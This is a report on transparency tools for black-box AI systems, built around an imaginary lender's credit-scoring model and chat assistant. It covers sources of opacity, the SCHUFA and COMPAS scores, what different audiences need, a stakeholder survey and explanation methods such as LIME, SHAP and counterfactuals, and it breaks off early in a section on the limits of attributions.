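# Transparency tools for black-box AI systems: what regulators, developers and executives need, how to build it, and what regulatory sandboxes can do

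## What makes an AI system a black box

An AI system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs, but the person who needs the reasons for an output cannot follow them. Many systems that already shape decisions about people are black boxes, including some used for credit scoring, fraud detection, search ranking and insurance pricing. Transparency tools make such systems at least partly understandable. They include explanations of single decisions, methods for examining a model's internal activity, written records, audits, and reports to a company's board.

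For example, an imaginary consumer lender runs two AI systems. The first is a scoring model that the lender built itself. It uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that they will fail to repay, and the lender turns down anyone above a cut-off. The second is a chat assistant on the lender's website, built on a language model rented from another company. It answers applicants' questions, including why the lender refused them.

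### Why parameters do not read as reasons

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule. For a trained model, the programmer writes only the general form of a calculation, with blanks for numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure then fills in the blanks, and nobody writes down a reason at any stage. For the lender's scoring model, the procedure repeatedly runs through past loans, compares each prediction with what the borrower did, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, traces the new risks of trained models to this difference from conventional software.

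The simplest scoring models use logistic regression, which is a weighted sum:

log-odds of default = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is a parameter. If the weight on late payments is positive, late payments raise the estimated risk, by the same amount in log-odds for every applicant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) shows that such a weight is less reliable as a reason than it looks. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A weight also records only an association in the data. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the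 model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks stack many such sums, and their individual weights no longer even look like reasons. A toy network with two units shows why. One unit subtracts an applicant's years of credit history from the number of credit accounts, and the other does the reverse. Each outputs zero if its result is negative, and the last step adds both outputs to the estimated risk. One more account raises the risk for an applicant with eight accounts and three years of history, but lowers it for an applicant with two accounts and ten years of history. Even in this network, which has only six weights, all plus or minus one, the effect of an extra account depends on the applicant. A language model has billions of weights and uses the same ones to produce text on unrelated subjects, such as loans and cooking.

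### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, where most people lack the training to read the material even when it is available. The third arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale they need to be useful, which make them opaque even to trained readers.

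The distinction matters because a remedy for one form does little for the others. Publishing a model ends secrecy but doesn't help a reader who lacks the training to understand it. Training can help that reader understand a short formula, but it hardly helps with a billion weights. One system can also have all three problems. The lender's applicants face secrecy because the company does not publish its scoring model. Its board could see the model on request but would not understand it. Its developers can read every weight and may still be unable to explain a particular refusal. With the rented assistant, the lender faces secrecy too, because the weights belong to the supplier.

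### A simple formula that its owner keeps secret

It is tempting to reserve the term "black box" for complicated models. Credit and crime scores show why that would be a mistake.

COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed its results from outside and reported racial bias. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula. It found that the score does not seem to depend linearly on age, contrary to what its creator had stated and ProPublica had assumed. After subtracting the estimated age component, it found that the remainder did not necessarily depend on race. The reconstruction is itself a hypothesis, so the dispute remains open, but anyone with the formula could settle the part about how the score is calculated.

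SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose ratings banks, phone companies and landlords consult. Critics long called its score a black box, according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), but in March 2026 the company introduced a new score with a public formula. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the twelve criteria and their points, including up to 264 for a record without payment defaults, up to 94 for twenty years at the same address, and 55 for having a mortgage. A person's score is the sum of these points, with a maximum of 999. SCHUFA says that people can now work out their own score without statistical expertise, and that it had to simplify its scores to make this possible. The old scoring used more than 250 features, according to Julia Gerhards, a consumer lawyer quoted in Leitz's *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score*.

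So disclosure did make the formula public, but it did not satisfy everyone. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose rating fell under the new formula although their finances had not changed. One of them called the drop "neither transparent nor justified". This person can use the published formula to see how the points add up, but not to learn why years at one address should bear on repaying a loan. Explaining the change from the old score would also require the old formula. The complaint has substance, because the ages of a person's oldest bank contract, oldest credit card and current address can together bring 244 points, while only 223 separate a perfect score from the bottom of the top class. Someone who has never missed a payment but gets almost no points on those three criteria will therefore miss that class.

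Some secrecy remains. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that research by two German news organisations found that SCHUFA keeps other scoring models beside the public one, including a score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejects the charge that it lacks transparency (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only around 25 percent of the companies that used its old industry scores have moved to the new one, and banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch. An applicant can therefore calculate the new score exactly and still learn nothing about why a bank refused them, because the bank used a different score.

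Cases about the old score meanwhile reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, it sent them tables of scores, rating grades and probabilities and pointed to further information online. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the court found such answers insufficient but sent the cases back because the lower court had not established that the scores had harmed the four. A claimant need only show that a refusal followed soon after SCHUFA passed on a score. A new German law, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, drops the condition of harm and requires the agency to explain its methods.

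One argument for secrecy is that people game what they understand. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending, and that such tricks may undermine a score's predictive power. This is a fair concern about some inputs but a weak one about others, such as years at an address, which applicants can't quickly increase. It gives no reason to hide a formula from a supervisor, who isn't applying for a loan.

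### Weights that anyone may download

The opposite case is a large language model whose developer publishes its weights, so the weights are no longer secret. If the person examining the model is an expert, technical illiteracy isn't an obstacle either. Almost all the opacity that remains is Burrell's third form, which comes from the scale and complexity of machine learning models.

A small language model, with seven billion parameters, performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each word fragment it produces. A person who did one of these operations every second, without sleep, would need more than four hundred years to check the arithmetic behind the first fragment of an answer, and would still not know why the model produced that fragment.

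Open weights are still useful. A customer who rents access can normally only send inputs and read outputs, while a researcher with the weights can also record the model's internal activity, alter parts of it and watch what changes. Openness may be incomplete, though, since a developer can publish the weights but not the training data.

A model's type does not determine how hard it is to follow. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. If the lender's scoring model were a weighted sum of three thousand engineered variables, its developers could correctly call it linear, but no one, including them, could comprehend the whole model at once.

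### Terms that people confuse

Much of the argument about black boxes comes from using the word "interpretable" to mean several things. Lipton surveyed research on interpretable models and found that papers claimed the property freely, although the term had no agreed meaning. He sorts the meanings into two families. The first is about understanding the mechanism, which can happen at different levels. A model is *simulatable* if someone can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether there is a proof that it will settle on a unique solution. The second family is *post-hoc* interpretation, which explains an output after the fact with words, pictures or similar examples and may reveal little about the mechanism.

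A human loan officer can justify a refusal, but nobody can inspect the brain that produced it. Lipton concludes that explaining a decision and exposing the mechanism behind it are competing notions, and he warns against giving up accuracy for transparency that nobody has justified. The comparison with people gives opaque models only limited support, because human justifications can mislead. Lipton notes that admissions officers have cited virtues such as "leadership" for decisions that disguised discrimination, and an algorithm tuned to satisfy its audience could produce far more excuses of the same kind.

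This report uses six terms to distinguish these matters. **Transparency** is the degree to which a given audience can obtain and understand the information it needs about an AI system. Lipton uses the word more narrowly, to mean understanding the mechanism, but regulators and assessors need the wider sense. For example, Poretschkin and colleagues treat transparency for users and affected persons, transparency for experts, and auditability as separate risk areas. **Interpretability** is an understanding of how a model computes its outputs, based on its structure or internal activity. An **explanation** is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced an output.

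**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually caused the output. Lipton gives the example of two models, one that chooses actions and another that puts the strategy into words. The second learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences can sound right while misdescribing what the first model did. The lender's assistant has the same defect because it did not compute the score. If an applicant asks about a refusal and the lender has not given the assistant the scoring model's actual grounds, the assistant will very likely produce a plausible answer about short credit histories, because text about refused loans usually mentions them.

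**Documentation** is the written record of how developers built and tested a system and what they meant it for. An **audit** is a structured examination of a system or its maker against stated criteria that produces a reported finding. Documentation contains claims that an audit can check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) want developers to make claims that evidence can support or contradict, and they propose third-party auditing as an alternative to self-assessment by developers.

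None of these things guarantees another. The lender could thoroughly document a scoring model that nobody can interpret. An auditor could compare refusal rates between men and women and find a disparity without examining how the model works. A formula as simple as SCHUFA's would be fully interpretable to its owner but opaque to every applicant if it were kept secret.

### Who has to decide what

How much of this a person needs depends on the decision they have to make. Finding out what people in each role ask for in practice takes surveys and interviews, but the decisions they make can be inferred from their jobs.

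The developer must decide whether to change the system. Suppose the scoring model gives a lower risk to customers with old arrears because the lender's staff phoned them every month and so recovered the money. This is the same problem as in the asthma example. If the lender stops the calls, the model will keep approving people who will now default. Accuracy on past loans would not reveal the problem, so only someone who can see what the score depends on will catch it in time.

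The regulator must decide whether the system is lawful. She needs evidence about many applicants to see whether the lender treats groups differently, and evidence about individual cases to see whether a refused applicant got the explanation the law requires. She must be able to rely on this evidence without taking the lender's word for it. If the product is not yet on the market, she may be able to watch a trial in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited testing programme supervised by an authority.

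The executive must decide whether to run the system, what limits to set, and who may switch it off. He doesn't need to read the weights to do this. For the scoring model, he can ask his own developers what they tested and what they could not establish. For the rented assistant, he depends largely on the supplier's documents and on tests from the outside. He must also decide whether the assistant may answer questions about refusals in its own words or only pass on the reasons the scoring system supplied.

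## What regulators, developers and executives each need to know

The lender's developers, its regulator and its executives face different decisions about the same two systems. Researchers who study explanations of AI often conclude from cases like this that transparency is relative to an audience, so that no single disclosure can serve everyone. Step by step, the argument is:

1. People want information about an AI system because they have something to decide.
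2. People in different roles have different decisions to make.
3. Different decisions require different information.
4. A disclosure that held all of this information would be unusable for most of its readers, or would show some of them things they should not see.
5. Therefore, no single disclosure serves everyone.

Without the fourth premise, the lender could publish everything and let each reader pick out what they need. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) supports the premise by warning that detailed explanations can overwhelm people and do not necessarily improve their performance. Confidentiality also supports it. The lender could explain a refusal by showing the applicant similar past cases, but *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) notes that this may reveal other people's personal data.

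The first premise has exceptions. A refused applicant may want an explanation just out of curiosity. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) also cites a legal argument that respecting people's autonomy requires explaining decisions that affect them. On that view, the lender owes the applicant reasons even if the applicant can't act on them. These exceptions only add to what people need, so they don't weaken the conclusion.

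Even the right information may not help if the person receiving it doesn't understand it. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain in which a method produces information, the information improves someone's understanding, and the understanding helps to meet a need. The same printout may improve a developer's understanding but not an applicant's. The paper also distinguishes between knowing whether a system has some property, such as fairness, and the system having it. An explanation can show the regulator that the scoring model is unfair, but someone still has to fix the model.

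### Sorting people by role

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system. *Creators* own or build it. *Operators* give it inputs and read its outputs, and *executors* make decisions based on those outputs. *Decision-subjects* are the people the decisions affect, *data-subjects* are the people whose records went into the training data, and *examiners* audit or investigate the system. In their loan example, the operators are the staff who deal with customers, and the executors are the senior employees who decided how a score translates into an offer or a refusal. With a route-planning app, the executor is the driver, so executors are not always executives.

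An executor who never operates the system probably gains little from seeing its internal workings, while a creator needs to see them to improve it. An examiner needs both the internal workings and explanations of past decisions, which Tomsett and colleagues say should be identical to the ones the system gave at the time. If the examiner wants to try variations on an old case, the system must also respond as it would have then. The lender would therefore have to keep every version of the scoring model it has used and the reasons it gave applicants, which may be expensive if the model updates continuously.

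Preece and colleagues sort people by motive into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They suggest that developers and theorists mostly want to know whether the system was built correctly, while users and ethicists care more about whether it does the right thing. Their "users" include the director of an insurance company, the staff who run its pricing tool and its clients. That category is too broad for this section, because a client wants to know about one price, while the director has to decide whether the company should use the tool at all.

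The director fits better into the class that Langer and colleagues call deployers, the people who decide where to bring a system into use. They list deployers alongside users, developers, affected parties and regulators, and give the example of a hospital manager who introduces a diagnosis system. Deployers want staff to accept the system and want it to comply with the law, while regulators want to be able to establish who is accountable for a mistake.

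Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications and collected almost thirty needs, from debugging to informed consent. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would meet these needs but did not test the claim. Where a publication did not say who had a need, the reviewers assigned the need to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. Such lists are sensible, but their frequent repetition in the literature shouldn't count as confirmation.

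A list of roles is still useful for checking that nobody is missing. Portugal's national employment agency uses a system that rates people's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high, and job counsellors use the rating to choose help such as retraining. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, report that counsellors saw the factors that most raised or lowered each person's score, and that officials received a bias audit of the whole system. But the developers had not considered the unemployed people. Someone rated low-risk might well want to contest the rating, because a higher one could bring better help.

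Bell and colleagues recommend that designers first identify the stakeholders, then each one's goal, then the question an explanation must answer, and only then choose a technical method. Following this order would probably have revealed the missing audience in Portugal. But only a test with real counsellors could reveal that the explanations made them more confident while making their decisions somewhat worse.

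### What professionals asked for

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, for 23 minutes on average. Only three participants explicitly said they wanted explanations of how the AI works, although the researchers had expected everyone to want more and better explanations. On a separate count, about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had received.

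Many participants wanted to work things out for themselves by varying the inputs and watching what changed. They wanted to learn how the system fails as well as how it works. They asked more often about the training data, and whether it matched the data now going in, than about the model's inner workings. They also wanted access to people, which documents and dashboards can't provide. Several had learned most by sitting down with the developers or finding an engineer they trusted.

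Many participants had to explain the system to someone else. One told Hoffman and colleagues about giving a commander a system's result while admitting that it was unclear where the result came from. The lender's executives are in the commander's position, because they will learn most of what they know about the scoring model from someone who had to understand it first.

Hoffman and colleagues' interviews suggest that roles don't match neatly to explanations. Nearly all the participants had held more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) similarly concluded from research with practitioners that the people who build, test and use a model negotiate what "interpretable" should mean. Hoffman and colleagues recruited through their own professional contacts,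 and all 18 participants had postgraduate degrees, so the interviews can show that people's needs sometimes don't follow their roles, but they can't show how often this happens.

### The objection that roles are the wrong categories

Suresh and colleagues argue that grouping people by role fails to separate what they know from what they need. A doctor and a patient can both be "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need different explanations because they know different amounts of medicine. An auditor may want the same feature-by-feature detail as a developer without having the developer's training. Someone who stays in the same job will also need different explanations after a year of working with the system.

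They propose describing knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be *formal* (from textbooks), *instrumental* (skill with tools) or *personal* (from experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject that the data describe, or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including improving the model, complying with rules, justifying a decision and contesting one. The bottom level has five immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives, so evidence of discrimination may help a developer correct the model, a regulator enforce the law and an applicant challenge a refusal.

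For example, the lender's staff who phone customers with old arrears may know nothing about machine learning, but they know why those customers paid, so they could spot the scoring model's mistake sooner than the developers. A scheme that treats debugging as a developer's need would leave them out.

Suresh and colleagues also use a loan example to argue that an explanation can be accurate but incomplete. It might correctly identify the parts of the model behind a refusal, and even the skewed data behind those parts, but omit the history that skewed the data. Their examples of such history are the difficulty former prisoners have in finding work and redlining, the American practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial grounds. A regulator investigating discrimination seems to need that history, though an applicant who only wants to know which debt to pay off first does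 not.

The objection succeeds against anyone who infers a person's needs from their job title alone. It is weaker against the argument from decisions, because a job brings duties and powers as well as knowledge. A regulator with a doctorate in machine learning could read the lender's code, but she would still have to decide whether the lender had broken the law, and she couldn't take its word for it. She needs the information that decision requires, in a form she has the knowledge to use. Roles are also practical, because nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 combinations, and no lender will design an explanation for each.

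### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked 400 people from three groups the same questions about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers (people who work in or advise on AI regulation and policy).

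The survey covered 13 transparency features. Six were things a user might meet while using a tool:

- labels that disclose AI
- plain-language explanations
- confidence indicators
- limits on proper use
- source citations
- the system prompts that guide responses.

The other seven concerned governance:

- training data information
- public documentation
- reports on social and environmental impacts
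- independent audits
- benchmarks
- privacy information
- ways to complain or seek a remedy.

Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and said whether a generative AI tool they used provided it. The researchers converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who answered yes, leaving out everyone who was unsure:

gap = importance (0 to 100) − availability (% yes among yes and no answers)

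For example, builders and end-users value privacy information almost equally, but end-users are less likely to report having it. Among builders, 80% said their tool provided it and the gap was 7 points, which implies an importance of about 87. Among end-users, 66% said so and the gap was 25 points, which implies an importance of about 91.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
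| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the 13 features | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average availability | 47 | 65 | 60 |
| Average gap | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The average gaps in the table come from the main text of Smith and colleagues. A note to one of their figures gives the gap for builders as 19.4 instead of 17, but the averages in that note imply 18.6. End-users have by far the largest gap whichever of these numbers is used for builders.

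Across the features as a whole, the groups again give similar ratings of importance and differ mainly in what they believe they are getting. Smith and colleagues read this as a sign of power, because builders have more influence over which tools exist and in what form. The data also fit a simpler explanation, which the researchers consider for privacy, that the information is equally available to everyone and builders just know where to look. The figures for system cards, documents in which developers describe a system and its tests, suggest that familiarity explains at least part of the difference.

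For confidence indicators, by contrast, all three groups report a large gap. Familiarity with the field doesn't close it, so a new feature would probably help more than a better guide to existing ones.

The gap is a rough measure. It subtracts a percentage of people from a rating, so a gap of 20 points has no meaning by itself. How unsure answers are counted also matters, since 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available. Leaving out the unsure respondents makes audits look more available than they are to someone who would have to find one.

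The survey also tested whether priorities change with the task. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is and chose the three features that would help most. All three groups favoured sources, explanations and confidence indicators. Each group then received a more serious task. End-users asked about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who chose limits on proper use rose from 12% to 44%. Builders had to choose a model for a customer chatbot, and the share who included at least one governance feature in their three choices rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers asked a chatbot about transparency standards for a briefing, and their choices changed little.

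This supports the argument from decisions, with a correction that fits the view of Suresh and colleagues. When everyone had the same task, the groups mostly wanted the same things, and what they wanted changed most when the task changed. But each group saw only its own serious task, so we can't tell from the survey whether end-users would have made the same choices as builders if they had been buying a model.

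The policymakers' results need particular caution. The researchers reached most of these policymakers through their own networks, and even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around the 49%. The survey therefore cannot show whether policymakers and builders differ on that question. The paper's main text and appendix also give different accounts of whether most builders came from networks or from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The source matters because the researchers' acquaintances are probably more familiar with documents such as system cards than most builders are.

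### Thin evidence on executives

Smith and colleagues did not survey executives as a group, and direct evidence about what executives need is thin. Most of the literature only classifies them as stakeholders. *XAI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg and Kuiper, 2020), for instance, lists the managers responsible for an application among a financial firm's stakeholders, and mentions that a developer could explain to higher management what biases a loan algorithm might have. Suresh and colleagues cite interview research that identified executives as one of four groups. They also cite an interview by Hong and colleagues with the head of AI at a bank, who needed to justify automated credit decisions to customers. That interview is informative, but a head of AI is not a typical executive.

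*A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) makes the most specific proposal. It suggests that an executive deciding whether to deploy a model across an organisation might get more from a model card than from a breakdown of how each input affected five individual predictions. A model card is a short document about how developers built and tested the model. The suggestion is plausible, because five predictions are weak evidence about thousands of future ones, but it comes from a study plan, not from results. Smith and colleagues' survey offers some indirect support, since builders shifted towards governance information when choosing a model for customers, a decision that executives may have to approve.

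The evidence on regulators is not much better. Advising on AI policy differs from inspecting a lender, and the survey's policy task did not ask anyone to decide whether a company had broken a rule. End-users also differ from people affected by decisions. For example, a loan applicant uses the lender's chat assistant but not the scoring model used to refuse the loan.

The table below therefore bases each audience's question and evidence on the decision that audience makes. The rows for developers and for people who rely on an output have the most support from interviews and surveys. The other three rows are based mainly on what those audiences have the duty, power or need to decide.

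| Audience | Decision | Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether and how to change the system | What do its outputs depend on, and where does it fail? | Tests on unusual cases, analysis of inputs and internal activity, reports from staff who know the customers |
| Person relying on an output, such as a loan officer or a user of the assistant | Whether to act on this output | How reliable is it in a case like this one? | Sources, stated limits, confidence indicators that someone has checked against real results |
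| Executive | Whether to run the system, within what limits, and who may stop it | What could go wrong, and what have the developers been unable to establish? | A short account of tests, incidents and open questions, the supplier's documents, an independent audit |
| Regulator | Whether the system and its use are lawful | Does the lender treat groups lawfully, and did refused applicants get the real reasons? | Results for many applicants, stored decisions with their original explanations, technical records, tests that do not depend on the lender's word |
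| Person affected by a decision | Whether to accept it, correct the data, contest it or change something before applying again | Why did this happen, are my data right, and what can I do about it? | Faithful reasons in plain language, the personal data used, a way to reach someone who can review the decision |

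## Explanations of individual decisions

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and figures on the scoring model's overall accuracy don't explain that decision. Researchers have developed several ways to explain a single output, and the best-known ones require only the ability to run the model. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which divide responsibility for one output among the inputs. LIME does this by fitting a simple stand-in model around one case, while SHAP divides the score itself among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result.

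To compare them, suppose the lender's scoring model has only two inputs, income and debt. The score is the estimated chance that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. One applicant with a good income and large debts scores 0.30. The table shows the average score when the model receives only some of her details and the rest come from other applicants.

| Details the model receives | Average score |
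|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Her income | 0.60 |
| Her debt | 0.40 |
| Her income and debt | 0.30 |

Her income is a good sign on its own but a bad one when combined with her debts, perhaps because past borrowers who ran up large debts on a good income often failed to repay.

### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near one case. Their method has six steps:

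1. Describe the case as a list of items that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the applicant's income and debt.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing some of the items at random.
3. Run the original model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is higher the closer the variant is to the original case.
5. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms, so that the closest variants count most.
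6. Report the coefficients of the sum as the explanation.

As a formula, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a variant, z′ is the same variant written as a list of ones (items kept) and zeros (items removed), D is a distance measure, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

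The choice of width can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. The loan example has only four variants, the four rows of the table. If the original case has a weight of 1, the variants with one detail missing have 0.5, and the variant with both missing has 0.25, the best-fitting sum gives income −0.03 and debt −0.23. If all four have equal weight, income gets 0 and debt −0.20. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the values approach −0.10 and −0.30. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

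Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The user can measure how well the sum fits the variants, and the lender could report this figure with the explanation. The readable items may also be unable to explain the decision. A list of which patches of a picture mattered can't explain why a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the model is reacting to colour.

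Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on posts not used in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but occurred almost entirely in the atheism posts. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted the classifier.

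### SHAP

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the team and the gap between this applicant's score and the average score as the winnings. The calculation starts from the average, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It then repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes:

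| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | 0 | −0.20 |

The two attributions add up to −0.20, which is the gap between 0.30 and 0.50. But income raised the score by 0.10 in one order and lowered it by 0.10 in the other, so its attribution is zero. A zero attribution therefore doesn't mean that an input was irrelevant, and the lender would be wrong to tell this applicant that her income played no part.

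For any number of inputs, the attribution to input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average score when the model receives only the inputs in S. With two inputs, both weights are ½, which gives the averages in the table.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. They also show that LIME produces Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula. This is a strong mathematical result about how to divide a score fairly, but it doesn't establish that an applicant or a regulator needs the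 score divided.

Calculating v(S) also requires deciding what it means for the model not to receive an input. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over people who share the known details. To simplify the calculation, they then allow inputs to be treated as independent, so the missing details can come from anyone. *SHAP*'s software uses this simpler version by default, according to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023). The choice matters when inputs are correlated, for example if high earners tend to have large debts. The simpler version may run the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, while the original definition can give credit to an input the model doesn't use because it is correlated with one the model does use.

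Computing time is another limit. A model with seven inputs has 128 sets of inputs to evaluate, but one with twenty has more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation might tell the applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if her debts had been €5,000 lower. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss such statements as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. A common method is to search for the smallest change that reaches the cut-off:

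minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ c

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model and c is the cut-off. The distance d often divides each change by the amount sⱼ that the input typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / sⱼ

Suppose debts typically vary by €10,000 and incomes by €20,000. Reducing the applicant's debts by €5,000 then has a distance of 0.5. But a higher income counts against her when the model also uses her debts, so she might also reach the cut-off by earning €6,000 less, which has a distance of 0.3. The search would pick this smaller change, and the lender would in effect advise her to earn less. This explanation is faithful and could help a developer spot a strange pattern in the model, but it is useless to the applicant. To give her a useful explanation, the lender has to limit the search to changes that a person could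 reasonably make.

The main advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone who can run the model can check it by entering the altered data. It also reveals less of the model than a formula does. But it describes only one route to approval when there may be many, and it assumes that everything else stays the same. In a model with more inputs, an applicant who pays off a debt and closes the account might also shorten her credit history. Approval is also no longer assured if the lender updates the model before she reapplies.

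### When methods disagree

LIME and SHAP gave different answers for the same four numbers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) investigated how often this happens. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable, so they judged disagreement by things like whether the methods had different top inputs, ordered the inputs differently or gave them opposite signs.

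The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a text classifier, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two other methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of almost zero.

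Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. In a linear model, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with an input) is the weight wⱼ, while the SHAP value under the independence assumption is wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ). An applicant with an average number of late payments therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for late payments, however large the weight is. The gradient correctly shows how one more late payment would change the output, and SHAP correctly shows that her late payments don't set her apart from other applicants. If a lender gives an applicant an attribution without saying what it measures, the applicant can easily mistake one kind for the other.

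*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses this by training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that correlated inputs create a deeper problem. Many equally accurate models may then rely on different inputs, and the paper proves that no ranking of those inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the lender could retrain its model on almost the same data and find that "age of oldest account" and "age of oldest credit card" had swapped places. A computer has checked the proof, so an error in the logic is unlikely, but the result's relevance to the lender depends on how much its own models differ in the inputs they rely on.

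### What attributions fail to predict

People often use an attribution to predict what the model would do if an input changed. In a *Nature* study of clinical trials, for instance, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences are unreliable in general.

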